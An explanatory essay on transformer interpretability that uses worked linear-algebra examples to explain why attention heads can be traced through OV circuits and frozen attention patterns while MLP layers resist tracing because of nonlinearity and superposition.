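# Attention and MLP layers in transformers: why one can be traced by linear algebra and the other resists it

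## What a transformer computes and what it means to trace it

A transformer is a kind of neural network, and almost all large language models are transformers. Given some text, such a model computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. It computes these scores using two kinds of layer that alternate. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons, an old and simple type of network) process information within a position (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*).

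Engineers choose the procedure for training a model, but nobody writes the algorithm that the trained model runs. Training sets the weights, which are the fixed numbers the model computes with, and researchers then have to investigate what those weights do together. Their field is called mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour.

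*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed how to follow information through attention layers with ordinary linear algebra, but it had no comparable method for MLP layers. Part of that difference is mathematical, and part comes from how researchers chose to divide the layers into pieces.

### From text to logits

Given the words "The keys near the door", a good model scores "are" above "is" as the next word, although the nearest noun, "door", is singular. Information about "keys" therefore has to reach the end of the phrase.

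The model first splits the text into tokens, here five, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up a vector for each token, a step called the embedding. A vector is a list of numbers, such as (2, 1), which one can also picture as a direction in a space with one dimension for each number. From then on the model keeps one vector at each position, called the residual stream and written x. Every layer computes something from x and adds the result back to x.

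Most of the reading consists of dot products. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. For example, (2, 1) · (3, −1) = 6 − 1 = 5. It is zero when the vectors are at right angles, and for vectors of a given length it is largest when they point the same way. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying a vector by a matrix means taking the vector's dot product with each row in turn. The matrix M with rows (1, 2) and (0, 3) turns (2, 1) into (4, 3).

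An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel, each with four weight matrices. At every position, a head multiplies x by W_Q to get a query, by W_K to get a key and by W_V to get a value. To update the position of "door", the head takes the dot product of the query there with the key at each position so far, which gives five attention scores. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The table of these weights for all pairs of positions is the attention pattern, A. The head takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by W_O and adds the result to x at "door". If most of the weight is on "keys", the head adds mostly information from "keys".

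The MLP layer that follows processes each position independently. It multiplies x by W_in, applies a fixed curve to each resulting number separately, and multiplies by W_out. Each number between the two multiplications belongs to one neuron. The curve is often GeLU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix W_U converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. A second softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

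The table lists the symbols and their sizes for a model whose residual stream has 768 entries and whose heads have 64. Most of the small models Elhage and colleagues studied had these dimensions. The MLP rows assume the usual width of four neurons per entry of x.

| Symbol | Meaning | Size |
|---|---|---|
| x | residual stream at one position | 768 |
| A | attention pattern of one head | n × n, for n tokens |
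| W_Q, W_K, W_V | query, key and value weights of one head | 64 × 768 each |
| W_O | output weights of one head | 768 × 64 |
| W_in | input weights of an MLP layer | 3,072 × 768 |
| W_out | output weights of an MLP layer | 768 × 3,072 |
| W_E | embedding | 768 × about 50,000 |
| W_U | unembedding | about 50,000 × 768 |

### Linear maps and bilinear forms

A map is linear if applying it to a sum of vectors gives the same result as applying it to each vector and adding the outputs, and if scaling the input scales the output by the same factor. Multiplication by a matrix is always linear. For example, (2, 1) is the sum of (2, 0) and (0, 1). M maps these two vectors to (2, 0) and (2, 3), which add up to (4, 3), the same output M gives for (2, 1). Applying one linear map after another is also linear, so a chain of matrix multiplications is equivalent to multiplication by a single matrix.

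The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that its outputs can take. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1 because every output is a multiple of (1, 2). For example, it turns (2, 1) into (4, 8). An attention head reduces 768 numbers to 64 and then expands them back to 768, so its combined matrix W_O W_V is 768 × 768 but has rank at most 64.

A bilinear form takes two vectors and returns a number, and it is linear in each vector when the other is fixed. Multiplying two numbers is the simplest example. With the second factor fixed at 4, (2 + 1) × 4 equals 2 × 4 plus 1 × 4. But doubling both factors quadruples the product, so multiplication is not linear in the two factors together. An attention score is a bilinear form whose inputs are x at one position and x at another. Softmax, which turns the scores into weights, is neither linear nor bilinear. Doubling the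 scores 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 raises the first weight from about 0.67 to 0.87 and lowers the last from 0.09 to 0.02.

### Splitting a prediction, and checking the split

Tracing an output means splitting it into contributions from specific earlier parts of the computation, then changing those parts to test whether the split is correct.

The splitting is easiest at the end of the model. The final x is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the heads and MLP layers. Because unembedding is linear, each logit is also a sum, with one term per component. Splitting a logit this way is called direct logit attribution, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full sum. Suppose that x has only two entries, and that the lead of "are" over "is" equals the dot product of x with (1, 3). If the embedding supplied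 (1, 0), a head (2, 1) and an MLP layer (0, 2), their shares of the lead are 1, 5 and 6. These add up to 12, which is also the dot product of the complete x, (3, 3), with (1, 3).

Without linearity, part of the output could not be assigned to any single contribution. For example, if the output were the square of the sum of two contributions, 3 and 2, it would be 25, but their separate squares, 9 and 4, add up to only 13. The other 12 comes from the two contributions together, and the arithmetic doesn't determine how to divide it between them. An analyst could adopt a rule, such as half each, but would be choosing that rule rather than deriving it from the model.

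Even the last step needs a small qualification, because real models apply layer normalisation, which rescales x by a factor that depends on x itself before each layer uses it. Ferrando and colleagues note that this operation becomes a linear map plus a constant if one treats the factor as fixed. The split is then exact for the run in question, though the factor will differ on another text. A larger limit is that the MLP layer enters the sum as a single term. Its share of 6 measures how far the layer pushed towards "are", but not how the layer computed that push.

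An exact sum can also mislead about causes. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) examines a four-layer transformer in which some heads consistently erase what earlier heads wrote. Suppose an early head adds 5 to the lead of "are" and a later head adds −5 by erasing that contribution. Both entries are correct, but deleting the early head would leave the prediction unchanged, because the later head would have nothing to erase. Someone who looked only at the list of contributions would greatly overestimate the early head's effect.

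Researchers therefore need to intervene in the model's computation. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on "The key near the door", stores one component's output, and substitutes it for the same component's output during a run on "The keys near the door". If the model's preference moves from "are" towards "is", the component carried information that affected the choice. Ferrando and colleagues give an example in which patching an MLP output changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France". A researcher can also replace an output with zeros or with its average over many texts, although zeros may put the model in a state that ordinary text never produces. A component can matter even if removing it changes little, because later components sometimes compensate for the damage.

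The parts in a trace can be features instead of whole heads or layers. A feature is a direction in the space of a model's activations (the numbers it computes on a given text) that stands for one property of the text, for instance that the subject is plural. Ferrando and colleagues report no universally agreed definition of the term, but most authors mean a property that people can interpret. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may also reuse units of information that people have no words for.

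A circuit is a set of such parts, with the connections between them, that accounts for a particular behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) define it as a sparse subgraph of the model's computation. The nodes are units such as neurons or features, and the edges stand for causal influence. The same unit at two positions counts as two nodes. To score a circuit, they set everything outside it to its average activation and measure the fraction of the original behaviour that remains, which is called the circuit's faithfulness. They also remove the circuit and keep the rest, which should leave little of the behaviour.

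*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traces subject–verb agreement, as in the example of the keys, in pythia-1b, a small open language model. One group of neurons activates strongly on plural subjects, but about as weakly on singular subjects as on words that are not nouns. A single attention head, head 7 in layer 13, carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural to the position where the model predicts the verb. There, some neurons promote the correct verb form and others seem to oppose it. The circuit uses around 1/6000 of the MLP neurons and does nearly as well in tests of necessity and sufficiency as the full set of components under study.

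That set excludes the first MLP layer at the subject, because removing this layer broadly damages the model. The paper takes this as a sign that the layer may construct the plural signal. If so, the circuit explains how the signal travels but not how it originates. Such partial explanations are common. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis can identify a real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. They also warn that most circuit methods explain the choice of one specific token, not behaviour that unfolds over many.

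### The framework of 2021 and what it left out

Elhage and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, compared their aim to turning a compiled binary back into readable source code. An earlier project had attempted this for a vision model, but they knew of no comparable effort for transformers. They studied models with at most two layers, all of them attention layers, whereas GPT-3, a large model of the time, has 96 layers and alternates between attention and MLP layers.

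"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" gives two reasons for leaving out the MLP layers. Attention heads raised problems that had not come up in the vision work, and the mathematics was cleaner with the heads alone. The paper also reports "much less success in understanding MLP layers so far" and calls this a major weakness of the work.

Their main method for analyzing attention runs the model twice. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second reuses those patterns instead of computing new ones. In an attention-only model, this makes the logits a linear function of the tokens, so the exact splitting described above extends from the last step back to the input. GeLU prevents this at an MLP layer. That left them to study neurons one at a time, as the vision project had done, and they found it much harder to form hypotheses about most neurons than about attention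 heads.

MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Many attention heads also exchange information with MLP layers, so Elhage and colleagues estimated that one could understand less than the remaining third without accounting for them. In a February 2023 note, co-author Chris Olah still described the lack of progress in understanding MLP layers as the paper's biggest weakness.

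The 2021 contrast thus rests on two obstacles to tracing MLP layers. The first is that GeLU is nonlinear, which no later discovery will change. The second is that single neurons may be the wrong units to study, because a model can store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Olah recalled in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) that the team had no way to extract features from superposition when it wrote the framework. With better units, an MLP layer might become traceable even though it is still nonlinear. We therefore need to ask separately how much of the contrast comes from the nonlinearity, how much came from the choice of units, and how much still holds in 2026.

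Recent papers disagree about which kind of layer is opaque. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review by Sawant and Krejčí (2026), still describes MLP layers as black boxes. Arora and colleagues, however, find circuits of plain MLP neurons that are as sparse and faithful as circuits of learned features. *HeadVis*, by Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), comes close to reversing the conclusion of 2021. It reports that MLP layers now have an imperfect but useful decomposition into sparse, mostly interpretable features, but adds, "We don't know how to do the analogous thing for an attention layer."

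## The residual stream: mixing positions and transforming each position

Whichever kind of layer is harder to read, both work on the same object: a table of activations, X, with one row per position and one column per dimension. For "The keys near the door", a model with 768 dimensions keeps a table of five rows and 768 columns, and each row is the residual stream x at one position. Every layer adds in another table of the same size. Counting attention and MLP layers alike, the table after L layers is

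X_L = X_0 + F_1 + F_2 + … + F_L,

where X_0 holds the embeddings and F_i is the output of layer i. Elhage and colleagues call the stream a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. They also note how unusual it is for a network to have a completely linear stream. Even ResNets, the most similar networks in wide use, apply nonlinear functions to theirs.

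### Two sides of the table

Multiplying X on the left by a matrix mixes positions, because it replaces each row with a weighted sum of rows. Multiplying on the right applies the same linear map to each position's vector independently. An attention head does both, multiplying X on the left by its pattern A and on the right by its weights W_V and W_O.

Suppose there are three positions, each with a two-dimensional vector. Let A have the rows (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), where the zeros keep each position from attending to later ones. Let W, short for W_O W_V, map any vector (a, b) to (b, 2a).

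| Position | x | A first | then W | W first | then A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 8) | (0, 8) | (0, 8) |
| keys | (0, 2) | (2, 1) | (1, 4) | (2, 0) | (1, 4) |
| near | (4, 4) | (2, 2) | (2, 4) | (4, 8) | (2, 4) |

The two operations can be applied in either order, and A ⊗ W (a tensor product) denotes both together. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) write it as a block matrix in their course notes, *Formulation*. If the three rows of X are laid end to end as a list of six numbers, A ⊗ W is a 6 × 6 matrix of nine 2 × 2 blocks, each equal to W multiplied by one entry of A. The block that leads from "keys" to "near" is 0.5 W.

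This matrix is very restricted. The small models of 2021 handled up to 2,048 tokens, so an arbitrary linear map from one table to another would need about 2.5 trillion numbers. A head has 98,304 weights in W_O and W_V, and it recomputes the roughly two million nonzero entries of A for each text.

An MLP layer transforms each position's vector separately. W_in and W_out multiply each row, and GeLU acts on each number individually. The identity matrix, Id, takes the place of A and leaves every row where it is. Changing "keys" to "key" would leave an MLP layer's output at "door" unchanged unless an earlier head had already moved information from "keys" to "door". The embedding, the unembedding and layer normalisation also treat each position separately, so information can move between positions only through attention heads. MLP layers can still affect what moves, by changing the vectors a head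 reads or where it attends.

An attention layer's output is a sum of separate contributions, one from each head, though the usual formula obscures this. The formula stacks the heads' results (their weighted sums of values) into one long vector and multiplies that by one large output matrix. The matrix splits into blocks of columns, one block per head, so multiplying each head's result by its own block and adding the products gives the same output. Suppose two heads produce the single numbers 3 and 5, and the output matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). The stacked formula gives (1 × 3 + 2 × 5, 0 × 3 + 1 × 5) = (13, 5). Taking the columns one at a time gives 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0) from the first head and 5 × (2, 1) = (10, 5) from the second, which add up to (13, 5). Programmers prefer the stacked version because one big multiplication runs faster. For analysis, Elhage and colleagues treat each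 head as adding its own output to the stream, independently of the other heads in its layer.

### Virtual weights and limited room

Because the stream is a sum and layers read it linearly, the weights alone determine the direct connection between any two layers. A late MLP layer starts by computing W_in x, which splits into one term for each earlier output. If an early MLP layer wrote W_out g, where g lists its neurons' activations, its term is W_in W_out g. Elhage and colleagues call the product W_in W_out the virtual weights between the two layers. Each entry gives the strength of the connection from one early neuron to one late neuron. For example, an early neuron that writes (1, 2) has a virtual weight of 3 − 2 = 1 to a late neuron that reads with (3, −1), and of 0 to one that reads with (2, −1). Heads also have virtual weights, using W_O to write and W_Q, W_K or W_V to read.

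Virtual weights describe only the direct connection. A layer in between may read the same output and pass on something derived from it, or cancel it, as the erasing heads in the previous section do. A large virtual weight also has no effect on texts where the early neuron is inactive.

A virtual weight of zero lets layers share the stream without interfering. A head with 64 dimensions can write into at most 64 of the stream's 768 independent directions, so two heads can easily write into separate subspaces, and a later layer can read from one and not the other. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues therefore think of the dimensions as memory, or bandwidth. They found that the embeddings and unembeddings mostly use a relatively small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest for passing information between layers.

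Even so, the stream has few dimensions for the number of neurons that share it. In a 50-layer model with the usual four MLP neurons per stream dimension in each layer, the first 25 MLP layers have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the last 25. Elhage and colleagues call the stream a bottleneck activation and expect it to be unusually hard to interpret, since many signals have to overlap in it. This is a major reason they worked with virtual weights instead of studying x directly. They also saw hints that some neurons free up room in the stream. These neurons write in nearly the opposite direction to the one they read, so they shrink whatever activates them.

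### Which vectors have meaningful axes

The architecture gives no reason to expect any single coordinate of the residual stream, such as the 417th, to represent something in particular. If one rotated x, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it in the same way, the model would behave exactly as before, because rotation preserves dot products. For example, (2, 1) · (3, −1) = 5. A quarter turn changes these vectors to (−1, 2) and (1, 3), and their dot product is still 5. A feature can therefore lie in any direction, and what each coordinate holds depends on how the model happened to be trained.

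By contrast, the coordinate axes matter for MLP activations, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU, a simpler relative of GeLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, so rotating a vector before applying ReLU can give a different result from rotating it afterwards. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and a quarter turn then gives (0, 1). If the quarter turn comes first, (1, −1) becomes (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Elhage and colleagues say that such activations have a privileged basis, meaning that something in the architecture encourages features to line up with the coordinate axes. Among a transformer's vectors, they list only tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations as having a privileged basis, so queries, keys and values do not have one.

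The MLP layer's neurons are natural units to examine, which the residual stream lacks. This would make the MLP layer easier to read if features lined up with neurons, but they often don't, largely because of superposition.

### What layer normalisation leaves behind

The algebra so far treats reading from the stream as a plain matrix multiplication and leaves out layer normalisation. Layer normalisation has four steps, shown here for a four-dimensional stream with x = (1, 1, 5, 5).

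| Step | Result | Folds into the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean, 3 | (−2, −2, 2, 2) | Yes: a fixed linear map |
| Divide by the standard deviation, 2 | (−1, −1, 1, 1) | No: it depends on x |
| Multiply by learned weights (1, 2, 1, 3) | (−1, −2, 1, 3) | Yes: a fixed diagonal matrix |
| Add learned biases (0, 0, 0, 1) | (−1, −2, 1, 4) | Yes: a fixed constant |

Subtracting the mean is linear because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. We can therefore multiply the first and third steps into the matrix that follows, say W_in, and treat the biases as a constant. This leaves only the standard deviation σ, a single number for each position and each normalisation. Dividing by σ is not linear, because doubling x also doubles σ and leaves the output unchanged, whereas a linear map would double the output.

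Since σ divides everything a layer reads at a position, it doesn't affect the relative sizes of the contributions. If an embedding, a head and an MLP layer contribute 1, 5 and 6, those values stay in the same proportions after the division. But different layers divide by different values of σ, and Elhage and colleagues warn that this makes routes through different sets of layers hard to compare.

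Whether σ is held fixed also matters for interventions. Suppose that (0, 0, 2, 2) of the vector above came from one head. With σ held at 2, deleting that contribution would halve what the next layer receives after the division by σ, from (−1, −1, 1, 1) to (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). In the real model, the deletion also lowers σ to 1, so the next layer still receives (−1, −1, 1, 1).

Elhage and colleagues suggested training models with batch normalisation instead. After training, it uses a fixed estimate of the mean and variance, so all of it folds into the weights.

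### How far the division of labour holds

An attention head can also transform a position without moving information between positions, although "attention moves information and MLP layers process it" is a good summary of the algebra. When a head attends only to its own position, A becomes Id, and A ⊗ W applies the same linear map to each row separately. Some heads attend mostly to the present token and have a W_O W_V that reverses much of its input. Elhage and colleagues suspect that these heads delete information, like the neurons above, perhaps only under certain conditions.

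An MLP layer works on one position at a time, but the vector at that position can hold information about more than one word. The vector at "door" may hold the fact that the subject is plural, the topic of the paragraph and much else that attention heads have moved there. Elhage and colleagues prefer the term "residual stream" to the older "embedding" partly for this reason, since they believe the stream often has subspaces dedicated to tokens other than the present one. An MLP layer at "door" can combine any of this information, but it can't fetch anything from other positions that isn't already in the vector.

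A theorem from *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2019) fits this picture closely. It states that transformers with trainable positional encodings can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a bounded domain, even if each block has only two heads of size 1 and an MLP layer with four neurons. The proof first rounds the inputs to a grid. Attention layers then give each position a number that is unique to its token and the whole sequence, and MLP layers convert each number into the required output. For example, the word "I" must receive different numbers in "I am happy" and "I am Bob", which requires a transformer in which positions can also read later ones. Averaging over the words would not be enough, because different sets of words can have the same average.

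The proof shows that the division of labour can work, but it is a poor guide to trained models. The construction uses one attention layer for each grid point for a single token, plus one more. With ten dimensions and a grid spacing of 0.1, that is ten billion layers.

Later theorems show that the division isn't necessary either. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention*, proved that two attention layers are enough for universal approximation without any MLP layer, because softmax attention can approximate a generalised ReLU arbitrarily closely. *Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation* (2025) reduces the requirement to one single-head layer plus linear transformations. Since everything else is linear, the nonlinearity has to come from the softmax, and so from attention patterns that change with the input. Holding the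 pattern fixed leaves out this part of the computation, which is partly why attention looks simpler to analyse than an MLP layer.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that in a stack of attention layers without the running sum, where each layer replaces the table instead of adding to it, all the rows quickly become identical if the learned weights are small enough. Each row of A is a set of weights for an average, and averaging makes the rows more alike. Similar rows also produce similar attention scores, which makes the next layer's averages more alike still. Apart from a constant factor, each layer cubes the remaining difference between rows, so a difference of 0.1 becomes 0.001 after one layer and 0.000000001 after two.

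The running sum prevents this, because the original rows always have a route that bypasses every layer. MLP layers can slow the collapse by stretching the differences between rows, but layer normalisation doesn't help. When Dong and colleagues removed the bypass from three trained models, BERT, Albert and XLNet, the rows rapidly converged. The MLP layers did not seem to help there, but the researchers caution that removing the bypass gave those layers inputs unlike anything in their training. The additive stream therefore makes the analysis convenient and also keeps the positions distinct enough for attention to move different information between them.

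### Designs that change the sum

In the plain sum, every earlier output reaches every later layer with a weight of 1. Some recent models drop this rule. *Hyper-Connections* (2024), from ByteDance, replaced the single stream with several parallel ones. Each layer reads a weighted combination of the streams and writes its output back to them in learned proportions. Between layers, a small matrix mixes the streams. The model computes part of these weights from the activations at each position, so they vary with the text.

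In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek found that mixing the streams accounted for 0.022 of the total 0.027 reduction in training loss. But it also made training unstable. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the product of the mixing matrices from successive layers could amplify a signal by a factor of up to 3,000. To prevent this, they kept all entries of each mixing matrix nonnegative and made every row and column add up to 1. Products of such matrices have the same properties, so the average across the streams is preserved at any depth. With four streams, training takes 6.7% longer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of models that uses this design, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes a modified version with four streams.

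Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) note in *Ablate and Rescue* that most interpretability methods assume one stream and don't transfer directly to models with several. The algebra can still be repaired. Suppose an early layer writes only to stream 1, a late layer reads only from stream 2, and the mixing in between passes a tenth of stream 1 into stream 2. The late layer then receives the early output multiplied by 0.1, and the virtual weights between them shrink by the same factor. With more streams and layers the factor takes longer to compute, but it is still one number for each pair of layers at each position. Like σ, it depends on the input, but one can record it on one run and hold it constant. Peng and colleagues did this with the mixing matrices when they deleted pairs of streams from a model with 781 million parameters. After they deleted streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 repaired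 82% of the damage to the predictions, while restoring stream 1 repaired only 67%, although the two streams looked fairly similar.

The extra streams may matter less than the design suggests. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) found that small models with four streams mixed them mainly in the first layers. After that, one stream supplied most of what the layers read and received most of what they wrote. Switching off the mixing in five layers out of six hardly changed how well the models predicted text from their training source, though the larger model did worse on one other collection. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) reports the same lack of mixing in three constrained variants. These results are hard to reconcile with the gains that Xie and colleagues attribute to mixing, unless a few early layers provide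 most of those gains or larger models use the streams differently.

In *Attention Residuals*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a more radical change by having each layer apply attention to the outputs of the layers before it. They argue that a sum with fixed weights keeps growing with depth and so dilutes each layer's contribution. In the equations given in *Depth Memory* (2026), each layer has a learned query vector. The model rescales each earlier output to a standard size, takes its dot product with the query, and turns the results into weights with softmax. The layer's input is the weighted sum of the earlier outputs. A version that needs fewer resources adds up the outputs within blocks of layers and applies attention only to the block totals. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a large model that uses blocks of eight layers.

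Each layer now receives its own mixture, so tracing can no longer rely on one running total that all layers share. The weights in a mixture add up to 1, so deleting one early output changes the weights of all the others. If the weights are held constant, the input is again a linear sum, and each virtual weight is multiplied by the weight the later layer gives to the earlier one. Softmax now complicates the connections between layers as well as attention between positions. But both designs compute their mixtures separately at each position, so information can still move from "keys" to "door" only through the attention heads.

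## What a head moves: the OV circuit is linear once the pattern is fixed

The vector a head adds at "door" depends on the attention weight it gives each position and on how W_V and W_O transform the vectors at those positions. These two matrices make up the head's OV circuit (O for output, V for value). They always act together as a single matrix, and when the attention weights are fixed, the whole head is a linear map.

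### Three steps become one

In symbols, the three steps that give a head's output at position i are:

1. Values: v_j = W_V x_j.
2. Weighted sum: r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j.
3. Output: h_i = W_O r_i.

Because W_O is linear, multiplying the sum by W_O gives the same result as multiplying each term by it:

h_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j.

Elhage and colleagues derive this for all positions at once. Steps 1 and 3 leave the positions alone, so in tensor notation they are Id ⊗ W_V and Id ⊗ W_O. Step 2 mixes positions and leaves the coordinates of each vector alone, so it is A ⊗ Id. To multiply tensor products, one multiplies the left-hand factors together and the right-hand factors together:

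h(x) = (Id ⊗ W_O)(A ⊗ Id)(Id ⊗ W_V) x = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) x.

W_OV is short for W_O W_V. Running a model with W_OV would be inefficient, since it has 589,824 entries and W_O and W_V have only 98,304 between them. The head's output depends on W_O and W_V only through their product, so multiplying W_V by any invertible 64 × 64 matrix and W_O by its inverse would change the values but not the output.

### What the head is linear in

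The head's output is linear in the source vectors x_j it reads, as long as the attention pattern A is fixed. In an ordinary run A isn't fixed, because the head computes it from the same vectors.

Suppose the text is "Keys usually", with x1 = (1, 0) and x2 = (0, 2), and W_OV swaps the two coordinates of any vector. At position 2, the head gives "Keys" an attention weight of 0.75 and "usually" 0.25. We can take these attention weights as given until we look at the head's query and key weights.

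| Source | x | W_OV x | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.75 | (0, 0.75) |
| usually | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | 0.25 | (0.5, 0) |
| Total | | | | (0.5, 0.75) |

The split by source is exact. If we double x1 and keep the pattern frozen, the contribution of "Keys" doubles to (0, 1.5), the contribution of "usually" doesn't change, and the output becomes (0.5, 1.5).

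In the real head, doubling x1 would also change the attention weights. Suppose the original weights came from attention scores of 1.1 and 0. Doubling x1 doubles the key at position 1, so (leaving out layer normalisation) its score rises to 2.2, and softmax gives weights of about 0.9 and 0.1. The output is now (0.2, 1.8). The contribution of "usually" drops from 0.5 to 0.2, although nothing about "usually" changed.

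To separate the two effects, one can use the two-run method of Elhage and colleagues, in which the second run reuses the attention patterns from the first. Write each token as a list of about 50,000 numbers, with a 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere. In an attention-only model, every step from this list to the logits is then a matrix multiplication, provided one also holds the scaling factors of layer normalisation constant. With one layer, the logits are

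(Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_U W_OV^h W_E) t,

where t holds the tokens and h runs over the heads. The first term is the route that bypasses every head, and each head adds one more term. Deeper models have more terms, but the logits remain linear in t.

The frozen run doesn't predict what the model would do with a different text. If one changes "keys" to "key" on the second run, the heads still attend where they did on the first, so the logits change only because the heads move something different. The frozen run therefore shows only what each head moved, given where it attended, and how that affected the logits.

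This is already enough for practical use. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) splits the logit of a model's first output token by layer, head and source position, again ignoring layer normalisation. It then sums the terms over spans of the prompt to compare how much two parts of the input contributed.

*TPA* (2025) points out that the split applies to logits, not probabilities, because the final softmax is nonlinear. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens with equal logits, and two heads each add 1 to the first token's logit. Either head alone would raise that token's probability from 0.50 to 0.73, a gain of 0.23. Together they raise it to 0.88, a gain of 0.38, which is less than the 0.46 sum of their separate gains.

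### Reading the circuit in words

W_OV maps one residual-stream vector to another, so it is hard for a person to interpret directly. Multiplying it by the unembedding on the left and the embedding on the right gives W_U W_OV W_E, which has one column for each source token and one row for each token the model could predict. Each entry is the amount the head would add to the logit of the row's token if it attended only to the column's token.

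In the example, let the rows of W_U be (1, 2) for "are" and (1, −1) for "is". The column for "Keys" then has a 2 for "are" and a −1 for "is". With a weight of 0.75, "Keys" adds 1.5 to the logit for "are" and subtracts 0.75 from the logit for "is". "Usually" adds 0.5 to both. The head therefore raises the logit for "are" relative to "is" by 2.25, all of it from "Keys".

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the matrix has about 2.5 billion entries. But its rank is at most 64, so we can store it as the product of a 50,000 × 64 matrix and a 64 × 50,000 matrix, which together have about 6.4 million entries.

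Elhage and colleagues searched the OV circuits of their one-layer models for the largest entries and combined them with the corresponding attention scores. Each resulting triple contains a source token, the token the head attends from, and the token whose logit the head raises. One triple is "Israel", "K" and "nes", where the last two tokens begin "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

The separation between where a head attends and what it moves also explains some odd mistakes. For a given attention weight, a source token has the same effect on the logits whichever token is attending to it. Suppose a head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and raises the logits of "mind" and "bay" to help predict "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". It must then also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors. These are probably the best evidence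 that the algebra describes something real, since it explains behaviour that would otherwise look arbitrary.

Even so, nobody can take in 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, because the algorithm is fully understood but too large to hold in one's head. Individual entries can also mislead. An entry may be zero only because another head attends to the same token and does the same job.

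Deeper models pose a further problem because multiplying by W_E assumes that the head reads embeddings, and multiplying by W_U assumes that its output goes straight to the logits. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) warns that if a component acts mainly through later components, projecting its output onto the vocabulary shows only a side effect. In its example, an MLP's output reaches the logits through a later head, so it must be multiplied by that head's W_OV before W_U is applied. Omitting this step can produce a plausible but wrong interpretation.

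### A test for copying

The most common pattern Elhage and colleagues saw in the large entries was copying, where attending to a token raised that token's logit. They looked for a single number to detect copying and settled on eigenvalues.

An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v that M only rescales, so that Mv = λv, where λ is the eigenvalue. Here M is the expanded OV matrix, and v is a weighted combination of tokens. A positive λ means that attending to this combination raises the logits of the same combination. For example, if v had positive entries for plural words and negative entries for singular words, attending to a word in either group would raise the logits of that group and lower those of the other.

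In a random matrix, positive and negative eigenvalues are equally common, and many are complex. By contrast, 10 of the 12 heads in one of the one-layer models had mostly positive eigenvalues. Calculating the eigenvalues takes little compute because AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues, which reduces a 50,000 × 50,000 problem to a 64 × 64 one.

The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries, and each diagonal entry is the effect of a token on its own logit. Positive eigenvalues therefore guarantee copying on average, but not for every token. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, the matrix with rows (4, −3) and (2, −1) has eigenvalues 1 and 2. Attending to the second token changes the two logits by −3 and −1, so that token lowers its own logit. This can happen because the eigenvectors, (1, 1) and (3, 2), are not at right angles.

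Elhage and colleagues also checked the diagonal directly and measured how often a random token raises its own logit more than any other. Both measures agreed with the eigenvalues and with their reading of the weights, so the finding of 10 copying heads seems fairly safe for that model. It is less clear what should count as copying, because in slightly larger models they often saw heads that copy some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words without copying any particular word.

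### Linear is not the same as legible

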